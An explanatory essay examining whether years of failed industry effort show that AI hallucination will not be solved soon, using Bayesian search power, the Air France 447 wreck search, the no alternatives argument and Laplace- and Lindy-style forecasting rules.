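# Does Failed Industry Effort Show That an AI Problem Will Not Be Solved Soon?

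## What does the argument from failed effort claim?

The argument from failed effort is that if capable, well-funded people have tried to solve a problem and failed, nobody is likely to solve it soon. A prominent example in artificial intelligence is hallucination, in which language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, state plausible falsehoods as fact. Companies have worked on this for years, and the models still do it.

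Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares present both the inference and its opposite in *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?*, a mid-2025 entry in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI. They note that a fix for hallucinations would be lucrative and that many people are looking for one. One could conclude that somebody will probably find the right idea fairly soon, or that the problem is "particularly pernicious and liable to stick around", since it had already survived a few years of work. Yudkowsky and Soares endorse neither conclusion. Their thesis requires only that reliable AI arrives eventually, and they say they don't know whether that will take one neat trick or an idea as disruptive as the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models.

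Facts that support opposite forecasts equally well do not, by themselves, justify choosing either. Anyone who chooses one is adding an assumption, and defining the terms and writing out the steps of the argument makes that assumption easier to see.

### Hallucination and abstention

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that language models generate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in the research paper behind that announcement, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

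The wrong dates came with no sign of doubt, which is typical. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of the wrong answers in its tests had no hedge. Models hedged more often when wrong than when right (24.7% against 11.1%), but 40.2% of the answers without a hedge were still wrong, so a reader learns little from the tone.

DeepSeek-V3 should have abstained, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". When a question has a single right answer, a model can get it right, get it wrong or abstain, and two models can have similar rates of one outcome but very different rates of the others. OpenAI compares two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never abstained. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Whether that is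 progress towards a solution depends on what counts as a solution, and people in this debate often mean different things by the word.

### The premises

Written out, the argument from failed effort has three premises and draws two conclusions in turn:

1. The problem is valuable to solve.
2. Able people with a great deal of money have tried to solve it.
3. They have failed.
4. So the problem is hard.
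5. So it is unlikely that anyone will solve it soon.

Many problems stay unsolved because nobody would gain much by solving them, so their age doesn't show how difficult they are. The premise about value excludes such problems. Solving hallucinations, by contrast, would be valuable. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a commentary from September 2025, describes a "crown" waiting for whoever builds a chatbot that stops making things up, and complains that three years after ChatGPT's release the industry had achieved only a "moderate reduction" in failures. These remarks contain the argument's first three premises.

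The premise about effort is weaker than it looks. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known sceptic of language models, put the investment at around half a trillion dollars and noted that hallucinations remained. But by his own account, the money went into a bet that ever larger models would reach human-level general intelligence. Some of it must have gone into making models more truthful; he does not say how much. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that companies have "spent years" on the problem with techniques such as retrieval-augmented generation, which gives a model relevant documents to answer from, and that accuracy has improved, "but not 100%". A year earlier, though, Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) had reported that companies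 did not always prioritise their own researchers' warnings about hallucinations. The size of the industry's budget therefore does not show how hard companies tried to fix hallucinations, which has to be investigated separately.

Even if the premises hold, inferring "it is hard" from "they have failed" assumes one explanation of the failure over others. People also fail because they tried too little or were rewarded for doing something else. Kalai and colleagues accept that hallucinations persist "despite extensive work on the problem", but attribute this to how models are scored. Most of the tests companies use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) repeats this argument in *Nature*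 and recasts hallucination as a problem of incentives.

If they are right, all three premises can be true of a problem that is not especially hard technically. Three of the four researchers did this work at OpenAI, which has an obvious stake in the more optimistic explanation. Their remedy may also be hard in a different way, because it requires a whole field to change how it scores its main tests. OpenAI speaks of a "straightforward fix" on the same page where it calls hallucinations "stubbornly hard to fully solve".

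Going from "hard" to "not soon" is a separate step, and people tend to take it without noticing. A problem's difficulty is how much work its solution needs, or how unusual an idea, and this alone doesn't determine when it will be solved. A hard problem can be nearly finished, and an easy one can remain unsolved for decades because nobody works on it. Marcus separates difficulty from timing in an interview from around the end of 2024, Hoffmann's *‘Not on the Best Path’*. He thinks the core problems of language models run deep and call for a new approach, but he also says that someone will have a better idea at some point, and that it "could come tomorrow or it might take a decade or more". He is confident about the difficulty and takes almost no view on the timing, which is consistent. To conclude that the problems will not be solved soon, he would need the further premise that the remaining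 work is large compared with the work people will do in the next few years, and nothing in the list above supplies that premise.

### Who argues this way

Marcus came closest to making the argument in its pure form in *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?*, which *Communications of the ACM* republished on its blog. New Savanna (2023), a blog that discussed the essay at the time, dates the original to 12 August 2023. Marcus wrote that there was "no concrete reason, other than sheer technoptimism", to think that solutions to hallucination and related problems were imminent. He said that researchers had been working on these problems for years, that he himself had been complaining for 22 years, and that "people keep promising the solution is nigh, and it never happens".

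The broken promises in that last complaint are a reason to distrust the people who made them, but a much weaker reason to think the problem is hard, since enthusiasts over-promise about easy things too. The 22 years count for far less than 22 years of effort at the present scale, because most of them passed before anybody was spending billions on language models.

Marcus then adds a different argument, that current technology rests on "autocompletion, not factuality". This is a causal claim that the architecture cannot do the job because of how it works. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, makes the same kind of claim without appealing to effort. "This isn't fixable," she told the Associated Press in a report of 1 August 2023, O'Brien's *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will…*. She said the trouble is "inherent in the mismatch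 between the technology and the proposed use cases", because a language model only ever picks a likely next word, and any correct answers it gives are correct by chance. Bender could have made this argument when the first such model appeared. Ten more years of failure would add little to her reasoning, and would not make it sound if her account of the mechanism is mistaken.

A proof of impossibility is a third kind of argument. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) derives a minimum rate of hallucination for models that predict text well, even under ideal conditions. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a stronger theorem by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. A sound proof does not depend on whether any company has tried and failed, though the theorems' assumptions may or may not fit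 the chatbots people use.

In conversation, people don't separate these claims. "Despite our best efforts, they will always hallucinate," said Amr Awadallah, the head of the AI company Vectara, in a May 2025 *New York Times* article relayed by IEEE ComSoc's *Sources* (2025). The first half of his sentence is about effort, but no amount of past effort could establish the "always" in the second half.

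An entirely new kind of model would affect these arguments differently. Bender's objection concerns systems that choose the next likely word, so it might not apply. Xu and colleagues' theorem should still apply, provided the new model is a computable system like any other program. The record of failure would be much weaker evidence, because those failures involved a different tool. Marcus included this kind of condition in a September 2023 prediction. He said GPT-5 would keep hallucinating if it was "just a bigger version trained on more data", and that the same was true of GPT-6 (GZERO Media, *Is it possible to create artificial intelligence that doesn't lie?*, 2023).

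Someone making this argument may also count the same evidence twice. Years of failure are some evidence that the architecture causes the problem, since one would expect failure if it did. But anyone who uses the failures to support that causal claim cannot also treat them as an independent reason for pessimism.

The optimists divide along similar lines. Raza Habib, who founded the AI company Humanloop, told a conference in London on 16 April 2024 that he was "optimistic that we can solve it". Asked how long it would take, he said, "Within a year." *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (Royle, 2024), which reported his remarks, also contains the phrase "obviously solvable". People sometimes attribute the phrase to Habib, but the report credits it to unnamed "AI experts". Habib based his optimism on how models are trained. He said that a model's confidence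 in an answer matches fairly well how often it is right, until companies tune the model to please human raters. The task, on his account, is to preserve knowledge the model already has. Habib and Bender disagree about nearly everything, but both argue from how the models work and neither relies on the industry's past failures.

The opposite argument is that so much money is at stake that somebody will fix the problem soon. Shane Orlick, then president of the marketing-software company Jasper, gave a mild version in O'Brien's report. He was counting on companies like Google to put energy and resources into the problem. "I think they have to fix this problem," he said, though he doubted that the result would ever be perfect. Yudkowsky and Soares lean a little this way too in their supplement, in *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, where they call the field good at overcoming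 obstacles.

The opposite, optimistic argument starts from the same value and the same effort but leaves out the failure. It also wrongly treats needing a solution as being able to get one. But it accounts for the work still going on, which the pessimistic argument leaves out. Past effort without result is evidence about the problem, while future effort could help solve it. They can both matter, and judging which matters more requires probabilities that the premises don't provide.

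### What "solved" and "soon" mean

People in this debate use "solved" in at least four senses:

- The model makes no false statements at all.
- The model abstains when it does not know the answer.
- The model errs rarely enough for a given use.
- The model makes fewer errors than a competent human would.

Awadallah's "always" and the "not 100%" in Axios belong to the strictest of these. It is also the easiest to meet. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that only says "I don't know" never errs. Nobody wants that model, so the demand must also include a useful number of answers, which makes it very hard to meet.

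When OpenAI denies that hallucinations are inevitable, it means that a model can abstain when unsure. Even a model that did this perfectly would still say false things. If it answers only when it is at least 90% sure, and its confidence is perfectly calibrated, up to a tenth of its answers will be wrong.

Some uses can tolerate much more error than others. Kalai and colleagues remark that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Habib thought that models could be useful even if hallucination was not solved, because people already cope with imperfect tools such as a page of search results. Orlick's marketing customers even liked the made-up material. Judged by what each use can tolerate, hallucination in 2023 was no obstacle for some uses and a serious one for others, such as legal research.

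A different test compares models with people. Marcus uses it when he says that models follow the plot of a film far less reliably than the average person does. A model could pass this test and still produce falsehoods every day, as people do. Bender adds that the errors that survive tuning will probably be in obscure places, where a reader is less likely to catch them, so a model with a human's error rate might still do more harm than the human.

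Some of the famous disagreement disappears once we distinguish reducing a problem from eliminating it. In June 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it would take "a year and a half, two years" to get hallucinations to "a much, much better place". In the same report, Bender denied that the failures would go away but allowed that tuning might make models right more of the time, so both could be correct.

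Ambiguity about what counts as success undermines the argument from failed effort. "They have failed" is plainly true if success means making no false statements, but much less clearly true if it means being good enough to draft an email. An observer who uses the strict standard to show failure, then predicts that chatbots will stay useless for years, has switched standards between premise and conclusion, so the years of effort do not support the prediction. "Success" has to mean the same thing from the third line of the argument to the fifth.

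"Soon" also needs a number. Habib said one year and Altman said up to two, while Marcus said "imminent" without giving a figure. One to three years is a reasonable reading of "near term" because it includes both optimists' dates and excludes the decade that Marcus regards as possible. This reading also makes the pessimistic conclusion modest, because the claim that nobody will solve hallucination within three years allows for a solution in the fourth.

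## How much does a failed search tell us about difficulty?

We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, to calculate how much a failed effort should change the probability that a problem is hard. The rule needs at least two rival hypotheses. Here, the problem is either *within reach*, meaning that existing methods and knowledge are enough to solve it, or *out of reach*, meaning that a solution needs something nobody has yet. An observer starts with some probability that the problem is within reach (the prior), learns that a large effort has failed, and arrives at a new probability (the posterior).

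### The power of a search

Take an observer who thinks the two hypotheses equally likely. Suppose the effort would have solved a reachable problem 90% of the time. Suppose also that it would have solved an unreachable one 10% of the time, since researchers sometimes stumble on the missing idea. Failure then had a 10% chance if the problem was within reach and a 90% chance if it was not, so Bayes' rule gives:

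P(within reach | failure) = (0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

For example, suppose there are a hundred problems, fifty within reach and fifty out of reach. The effort leaves five of the reachable problems and forty-five of the unreachable ones unsolved, so five of the fifty unsolved problems, or 10%, are within reach.

If the effort solves only 40% of reachable problems, thirty of them remain unsolved, alongside the same forty-five unreachable ones. Thirty out of seventy-five is 40%, so the observer's estimate that the problem is reachable falls only from 50% to 40%.

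The figure that changed from 90% to 40% is the power of the search, which is the chance that it would have found a solution if one had been within reach. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable failure is if the problem is out of reach than if it is within reach, depends mostly on power. It is 9 for the strong search and 1.5 for the weak one. The assumption about lucky breakthroughs matters much less. If luck could never solve an out-of-reach problem, the two posteriors would be 9% and 38%.

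Observers also start from different priors. Keeping the 10% chance of a lucky breakthrough, the probability that the problem is within reach after a failure comes out as follows:

| Prior | Power 90% | Power 40% | Power 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 31% | 73% | 80% |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 20% | 3% | 14% | 20% |

A search with 10% power does not change any prior, because it was no more likely to solve a reachable problem than an unreachable one.

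Spending affects this calculation only if it raises the power of the search. Someone who infers a power of 90% from the size of the industry's budget is guessing the number that the answer depends on.

Any sensible search is more likely to solve a problem that is within reach than one that isn't, so failure always lowers the probability that the problem is within reach, if only slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two opposite conclusions, and the pessimistic one has the direction of this update right. An optimist can reply that the search was weak, or that much more work is coming, but cannot treat the failure itself as a good sign. The spending may be a good sign, because companies prefer to fund problems that their researchers think they can solve, but that is a reason for a higher prior, which the failure then lowers.

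### Ten attempts, or one attempt ten times

"Ten companies have tried" sounds like ten pieces of evidence. Suppose each company had a 20% chance of solving the problem if it was within reach, and suppose their attempts were independent, so that one company's bad luck had no bearing on another's. The chance that all ten would miss a reachable problem is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, about 11%. Together they make a search with 89% power, and their failure takes a 50% prior down to 11%. (This keeps the group's combined chance of solving an unreachable problem at 10%.)

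If instead all ten companies ran the same attempt, with the same method, data and blind spots, they would succeed or fail together. The group's power is then 20%, the same as one company's. Their failure lowers the probability from a prior of 50% to 47%, just as one company's failure would, although the industry has spent ten times as much.

Real fields fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that, if the problem is within reach, there is a 50% chance that the method all ten companies share can solve it. If it can, each company independently has a 40% chance of making it work, so each still has a 20% chance overall. But the chance that all ten fail on a reachable problem is now just over 50%, because half the time the shared method cannot solve it. The posterior probability that the problem is within reach is 36%, and further failures with the same method would leave it there, to the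 nearest per cent. The ten failures therefore provide about as much evidence as three independent ones.

If the problem is within reach, the same ten failures lower the probability that the shared method can solve it from 50% to 0.6%. So a long run of failures by similar teams can be strong evidence that their approach will not work but only weak evidence that the problem is out of reach. Laboratories that all train transformers on large amounts of text are closer to this case than to ten independent attempts. Marcus thinks that language models have deep problems but that someone could have a better idea tomorrow, which is about what one would expect from a person who has made this update.

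### The search for Air France Flight 447

Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Search teams looked for the wreck for two years without success. During that time, in July 2010, the BEA, the French air-accident investigator, asked a group of analysts to work out where the wreck was most likely to be, given the failed searches. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how they did it.

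Stone and colleagues began with a map of probabilities that ignored the searches. The aircraft had stopped sending messages about four minutes after reporting its last position, so the BEA concluded that it had crashed within 40 nautical miles of that point. The map combined three estimates of where in that circle the wreck might be. The first, weighted at 35%, treated every location as equally likely. The second, also weighted at 35%, assumed the wreck was fairly close to the last position, as in nine earlier accidents in which pilots lost control at cruising altitude. The third, weighted at 30%, came from tracing the drift of recovered bodies backwards using the winds and currents.

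They represented this prior as 75,000 points on the ocean floor, each a possible resting place. For each failed search they estimated the chance, p, that it would have found the wreck at a given point. They multiplied the weight of that point by 1 − p, then rescaled all the weights so that they again added up to one. This is the same update as above, with 75,000 hypotheses in place of two. They applied it to four searches in order:

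| Search | Dates | Assumed chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and ships looking for floating debris | 1–6 June 2009 | Calculated for each point, but with a 70% chance that the search was ineffective |
| Ships listening for the locator beacons | 10 June–10 July 2009 | 77% within 1,730 metres of a ship's track |
| Sonar scan of the seabed | August 2009 | 90% in the area scanned |
| Sonar scan of the seabed | April–May 2010 | 90% in the areas scanned |

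The 70% in the top row is a judgement about the search's power. On the analysts' assumptions, aircraft should have spotted something before the sixth day. They allowed that the search had probably been bad for reasons they did not know, rather than concluding that the wreck must be somewhere unexpected.

The failed search for the beacons misled Stone and colleagues. Each of the aircraft's two flight recorders carried a beacon that should have sent out a signal on contact with water. Based on earlier crashes, they put the chance that a given beacon had survived at 80%, and they estimated that a ship passing close enough had a 90% chance of hearing a working one. If the beacons survived or broke independently, the ships had a 92% chance of hearing at least one. If the beacons were mounted so close together that they would survive or break together, the chance was 72%, the same as for a single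 beacon. Stone and colleagues gave the second case three-quarters of the weight and settled on 77%.

Every point near a ship's track therefore kept only 23% of its weight before rescaling. The wreck was in that area, so the failed search made its true location look much less likely, even though the analysts had allowed for broken beacons. If they had been certain that the beacons worked, those points would have kept at most a tenth of their weight.

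The analysts still doubted that the beacons had worked, so they also drew a map on the assumption that neither had. In that case, the ships' failure to detect a signal was no evidence that the wreck lay elsewhere, and the area they had covered regained its probability. The wreck lies in a high-probability area of this map. The 2011 search began near the centre of the circle and found the wreck on 3 April, after a week, some 14,000 feet down. The BEA later recovered one of the recorders with its beacon attached, but the beacon gave no signal when connected to a fully charged battery.

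If a search detects nothing, the wreck may be elsewhere or the equipment may have failed, and the silence should raise the probability of both. By the analysts' figures, if the beacons survive or break together, the chance that they are broken is 20% before the search. It rises to 71% if ships within range of the wreck detected nothing. Drawing two separate maps did not capture this change in probability. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, agreed that one calculation covering both the beacons and the location would have been better, because it would also have given the BEA a probability that the beacons had failed.

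The statistician Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, pointed out that a Bayesian analysis accounts only for the uncertainties that the analysts choose to include. If they had simply assumed that the area where the wreck lay had been searched and was empty, he wrote, they would not have found it. Stone and colleagues claim that planning the 2010 search without the Bayesian method delayed the discovery by up to a year, but Welsh thought that better information and beliefs might explain more of the difference between that search and the successful one than better technique.

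The sonar scans show that a failed search is stronger evidence when the searchers have checked that their method works. The sonar had picked up objects as small as oil drums on the seabed, so the teams knew it was working, and an empty scan was good evidence that the area was empty. Nobody had a comparable check on the beacons. Stone and colleagues also note that manufacturers and operators tend to overestimate what their sensors can detect, so they put no sensor's chance of detection above 90%. For a technical problem, the comparable check would be whether the same teams and methods had solved similar problems.

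The aircraft was certainly somewhere in the circle, so each failed search made it more likely to be in the areas not yet searched. A technical problem is different because it may not be solvable with any existing method. In the example of the ten companies with a shared method, the failures raise the probability that a different existing method would work from 25% to 36%, but they also raise the probability that the problem is out of reach from 50% to 64%. Failure can therefore be a good reason to try a different method and also a reason to think a solution is less likely than before.

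### The argument from ignorance

In an argument from ignorance, someone concludes that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or that it is true because nobody has shown it to be false. Logic textbooks have long listed this as a fallacy. A typical example is the argument that ghosts must exist because nobody has proved that they don't. The argument from failed effort is related, since it uses the lack of a solution as evidence that no solution is close.

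In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) defend some arguments from ignorance, pointing out that they have the same structure as uncontroversial inductive reasoning. They argue that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) extend the idea to other supposed fallacies, such as begging the question, which they say can be strong or weak depending on their content.

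How likely a search was to find something if it existed explains well why some arguments from ignorance are good and others are bad. Somebody who looks in the fridge, sees no milk and concludes that there is none has made a good argument from ignorance, because a look in the fridge nearly always finds the milk if it is there. The argument that ghosts exist because nobody has disproved them is bad, because nobody has a test that would have shown there were none. The lack of a disproof is about equally likely whether ghosts exist or not, so it should not change our opinion of whether they do.

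This defence shows that the argument from failed effort is not a fallacy, but it does not make the argument strong. The defence also applies to optimists who say that a fix must be possible because nobody has proved otherwise. Their argument is only as strong as the search for a proof of impossibility, so it is weak if few people have looked for one or if such proofs are hard to find even when a fix is impossible.

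### The no alternatives argument

Physicists sometimes trust a theory they cannot yet test, because years of searching have produced no rival. On the Oxford University Press blog, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger give the example of the Higgs particle. From the mid-1980s, long before the CERN laboratory found it, physicists were fairly sure that it existed, because nothing else seemed able to make particle physics consistent. Defenders of string theory reason the same way, but experiments have not yet confirmed it.

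Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that this kind of reasoning can be valid. Their proof uses four quantities:

- T is the claim that the theory agrees with all past and future observations.
- F is the fact that scientists have looked for an alternative and not found one.
- Y is the unknown number of alternatives that exist.
- D is the difficulty of the problem, which includes how clever the scientists are and what computers, experiments and mathematics they have.

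They then assume five conditions:

1. Once we know how many alternatives exist, learning that nobody has found one tells us nothing more about T.
2. The number of alternatives and the difficulty of the problem are independent.
3. More alternatives never make failure likelier, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. More alternatives never make T likelier.
5. There are at least two possible values of Y, both with some probability, for which the smaller number makes T strictly more likely, and also makes F strictly more likely at some level of difficulty.

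The theorem is that, under these conditions, P(T | F) > P(T). In words, failing to find an alternative raises the probability that the theory is right. To prove it, Dawid and colleagues show that the sign of the change depends on this sum, taken over every pair of values i and k for the number of alternatives and every level of difficulty j:

½ Σ d(j) y(i) y(k) × [t(i) − t(k)] × [f(i, j) − f(k, j)]

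Here d(j) is the prior probability of difficulty j, y(i) is the prior probability of i alternatives, t(i) is the probability of T given i alternatives, and f(i, j) is the probability of failure given i alternatives and difficulty j. By conditions 3 and 4, both brackets are at least zero if i is the smaller number and at most zero if it is the larger. Their product is therefore never negative, and condition 5 makes at least one product positive, so the sum is positive. A further theorem allows for infinitely many alternatives, provided that one is not certain there are infinitely many.

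Condition 2 may not hold, since a complicated problem might also have more or fewer answers. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proves a more general version of the theorem that addresses this assumption.

The theorem shows that failure to find alternatives to a theory T raises the probability of T, but not by how much. Dawid and colleagues point out that failure also raises the probability that the problem is too hard for present-day science, and may raise it by more. For example, suppose there are equally likely to be no alternatives or three, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. T has a 90% chance of being right if there are no alternatives and a 30% chance if there are three. If three exist, scientists fail to find any of them 20% of the time when the problem is easy and 90% of the time when it is hard. If none exist, they always fail. Their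 failure then raises the probability of T from 60% to 69%, and the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 61%.

The difficulty of the problem is a rival explanation that a defender of string theory would rather rule out, but it is the conclusion of the argument from failed effort. In this model, though, difficulty is relative to the people and tools of the day. If a search failed mostly for lack of computing power or mathematics, its failure is little evidence about what will happen once people have more of either, whereas a search that failed because there is almost nothing to find would keep failing however good the tools became. We cannot tell from the failure alone which explanation is right.

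Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the formal argument guarantees some confirmation of T, but not a useful amount. The theorem holds even if the probability of T rises by only a millionth. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, takes Menon to mean that the result is significant only under implausible, specially chosen priors about the number of alternatives. He replies that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful research field. That may well be right for particle physics, but it implies that the argument's strength comes from facts about the field as well as from the failed search.

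Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument*, raised an earlier objection to condition 4. He asks why the number of rivals should affect a theory's probability. Scientists do not pick their theories at random from a set of rivals, and an empiricist who counts only a theory's own predictions as evidence has no reason to accept the condition. He also gives a counterexample with ten equally probable hypotheses, five of which imply some background claim. When one of those five is ruled out, he says, the probability of the other four falls slightly. The counterexample fails because ordinary updating gives each of the nine remaining hypotheses 11%, which already accounts for the background claim becoming less likely. He gets a lower figure for the four only by updating on that change a second time. His general objection does not depend on the example, though, and it is fair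 against anyone who claims to have proved empiricism wrong.

This objection doesn't work against the argument from failed effort, because that argument is about the problem and needs no assumption about whether a theory is true. Menon's objection does apply. A failed search with little power also makes a problem look harder, but only negligibly.

In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), Dawid accepts that nobody can show the no alternatives argument to be significant on its own. He would strengthen it with a track record. If other theories in the same field also lacked rivals, and experiments later confirmed them, physicists have reason to expect the same of the next one. The equivalent for failed effort would be a record of problems that had resisted comparable work, showing how many were solved within a few years and how many are still open.

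## What chance of success next year do years of failure imply?

So far we have used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a problem is within reach. To forecast next year, we need a hazard rate, which is the chance of a solution in the next unit of time, given none so far. Statisticians have simple rules for estimating this rate when all we know is how many years people have worked on a problem without success. The rules are crude, but they show how much pessimism the years of failure alone can justify, which isn't much for a problem people have worked on for only a few years.

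### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure we can be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, call his answer the oldest Bayesian account of such reasoning after Bayes's own. If we treat each year spent on an unsolved problem as one trial, then by Laplace's rule the chance of success in the next year after n failed years is 1/(n + 2).

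The rule assumes that every year has the same chance of success, p, and that before the first year every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, an entry in an online mathematics reference, explains the result with billiard balls. The first ball stops at a random point between the left and right sides of the table, and p is its distance from the left side as a fraction of the table's width. Each year then gets its own ball, and the year is a success if that ball stops to the left of the first one. After n failures, the first ball is the leftmost of n + 1. The next year succeeds only if its ball stops to the left of them all, which has a chance of 1/(n + 2) because each of the n + 2 balls is equally likely to be the leftmost.

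For a problem that has no natural trials, the answer depends on how we divide time into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes in ten years and want the chance of another quiet decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. Their answers differ because their choice of trial gave them different priors. Before seeing any data, the first gave a quiet decade a 1 in 2 chance, and the second gave it a 1 in 11 chance.

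Sevilla and Erdil remove the slices by working in continuous time. Let k be the unknown hazard rate, so that the chance of no success in T years is e^(−kT). They look for a prior on k that stays the same whether we count in days or in years, and the only one is proportional to 1/k. After a period without any success, though, this prior makes it certain that no success will ever come, which is absurd. They therefore add one imaginary success to the record, which here amounts to using a flat prior on k. The chance of no success in a further t years is then

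∫ T e^(−kT) × e^(−kt) dk = T/(T + t), with k running from zero to infinity,

so the chance of success is t/(T + t). Laplace's rule gives the same answer if we cut the years into ever smaller trials.

| Years of failure | Next year, Laplace | Next year, time-invariant | Next three years, Laplace | Next three years, time-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 25% | 43% | 50% |
| 10 | 8% | 9% | 21% | 23% |
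| 50 | 2% | 2% | 6% | 6% |

If "soon" means within three years, fifty years of failure suggest that a solution will not come soon. After only three years of failure, the chance of a solution in the next three years is about even.

### Gott's argument and the Lindy effect

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) describes how the astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the time-invariant formula by another route. Suppose we come across something at a random moment in its life. There is a 50% chance that it is in the second half of its life, and so will last at most as long again as it already has. More generally, if it is T years old, the chance that it ends within t years is t/(T + t). Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and used this argument to predict, with 50% confidence, that it would last between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

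Gott also tested the argument on the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared in 1993. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within the ranges he had given a 95% chance. But the ranges were very wide, going from nine more days to 39 more years for a play that had been running for a year.

Ord uses human lifespans to show that forecasts can succeed in this sense and still be terrible. If we guessed, in every year of everyone's life, that they would live as long again as they already had, half our guesses would be too low and half too high. But we would be giving a ten-year-old ten more years and an eighty-year-old eighty more. The guesses would be calibrated across all the times we made them, but useless for most of the people. The guarantee also depends on making the forecast at a random moment, whereas people tend to ask for a forecast about a problem just after a breakthrough or an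 embarrassing failure.

The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted longer to go on lasting longer. Unsolved problems show it exactly under the time-invariant rule, since the median wait for a solution always equals the problem's age. The problem need not be getting harder, because Ord shows that the effect arises even if the hazard rate never changes, as long as we don't know what it is. For example, a radioactive atom of an unknown isotope doesn't become more stable as we watch it, but each hour without a decay makes it more likely that the atom is a more stable isotope. Each year of failure likewise lowers our estimate of the hazard rate, even if the rate itself stays the same.

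One comment on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a LessWrong post, objects that technology improves, so later years should have a better chance of success than earlier ones. Ord's analysis covers this case. If the hazard rate rises in proportion to time, and we are unsure only of its scale, the chance of success next year is 44% after three years of failure, 17% after ten and 4% after fifty. These figures are nearly twice those in the table, but they still fall as the years of failure add up, as they would for any hazard rate that grows as a power of time. If the hazard rate grows exponentially, the Lindy effect disappears, and the amount of work that goes into AI has grown roughly exponentially.

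### The effort clock

Suppose that success depends on work done, so that we should measure a problem's age in effort. If a total effort E has failed, the time-invariant rule gives a further effort e a chance of e/(E + e). Now let effort grow by a fraction g every year. When it doubles yearly, five years of work might be 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, or 31 in all, and the sixth year adds 32. In general, once growth has continued for long enough, next year adds about g times everything that came before, so the chance of success next year is

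g/(1 + g).

The chance of success next year is 50% if effort doubles every year and 33% if it grows by half every year, regardless of the problem's age. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* reaches a parallel result from Gott's argument. If the number of people who wonder when advanced AI will arrive grows exponentially, a random member of that group should expect to be about one doubling from the end.

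Later work may achieve less than earlier work, because researchers try the best ideas first or duplicate each other's efforts. We can represent this by letting effective effort be total effort raised to a power λ below 1. The chance of success next year is then 1 − (1 + g)^(−λ), and the chance over three years is 1 − (1 + g)^(−3λ).

| Yearly growth in effort | Next year, λ = 1 | Next year, λ = 0.5 | Next three years, λ = 1 | Next three years, λ = 0.5 |
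|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13% | 7% | 34% | 19% |
| 26% | 21% | 11% | 50% | 29% |
| 50% | 33% | 18% | 70% | 46% |
| 100% | 50% | 29% | 88% | 65% |

The rows for 15% and 26% correspond to figures in *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, another entry in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. According to a note there, between 2012 and 2025 private investment in AI grew more than twentyfold, the number of research teams grew sixfold, and the major conferences became nine to ten times larger. If growth was steady over those thirteen years, investment grew about 26% a year, teams 15% and conferences 18–19%. The effort clock then gives a chance of success next year of about 21%, 13% or 16%, respectively. Counting calendar years from 2012 would give 7%.

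The figures for people look reasonable. In a 2021 report on AI forecasting, Tom Davidson found estimates of yearly growth in AI researchers ranging from 3% to 21%, and he preferred 11%, based on peer-reviewed papers. Investment is a weaker measure of effort, since the money can go to higher salaries and more expensive chips without producing more ideas. A thirteen-year average is also a poor guide to the latest rate. And all these figures describe AI as a whole, so they apply to hallucinations only if work on hallucinations grew at the same pace.

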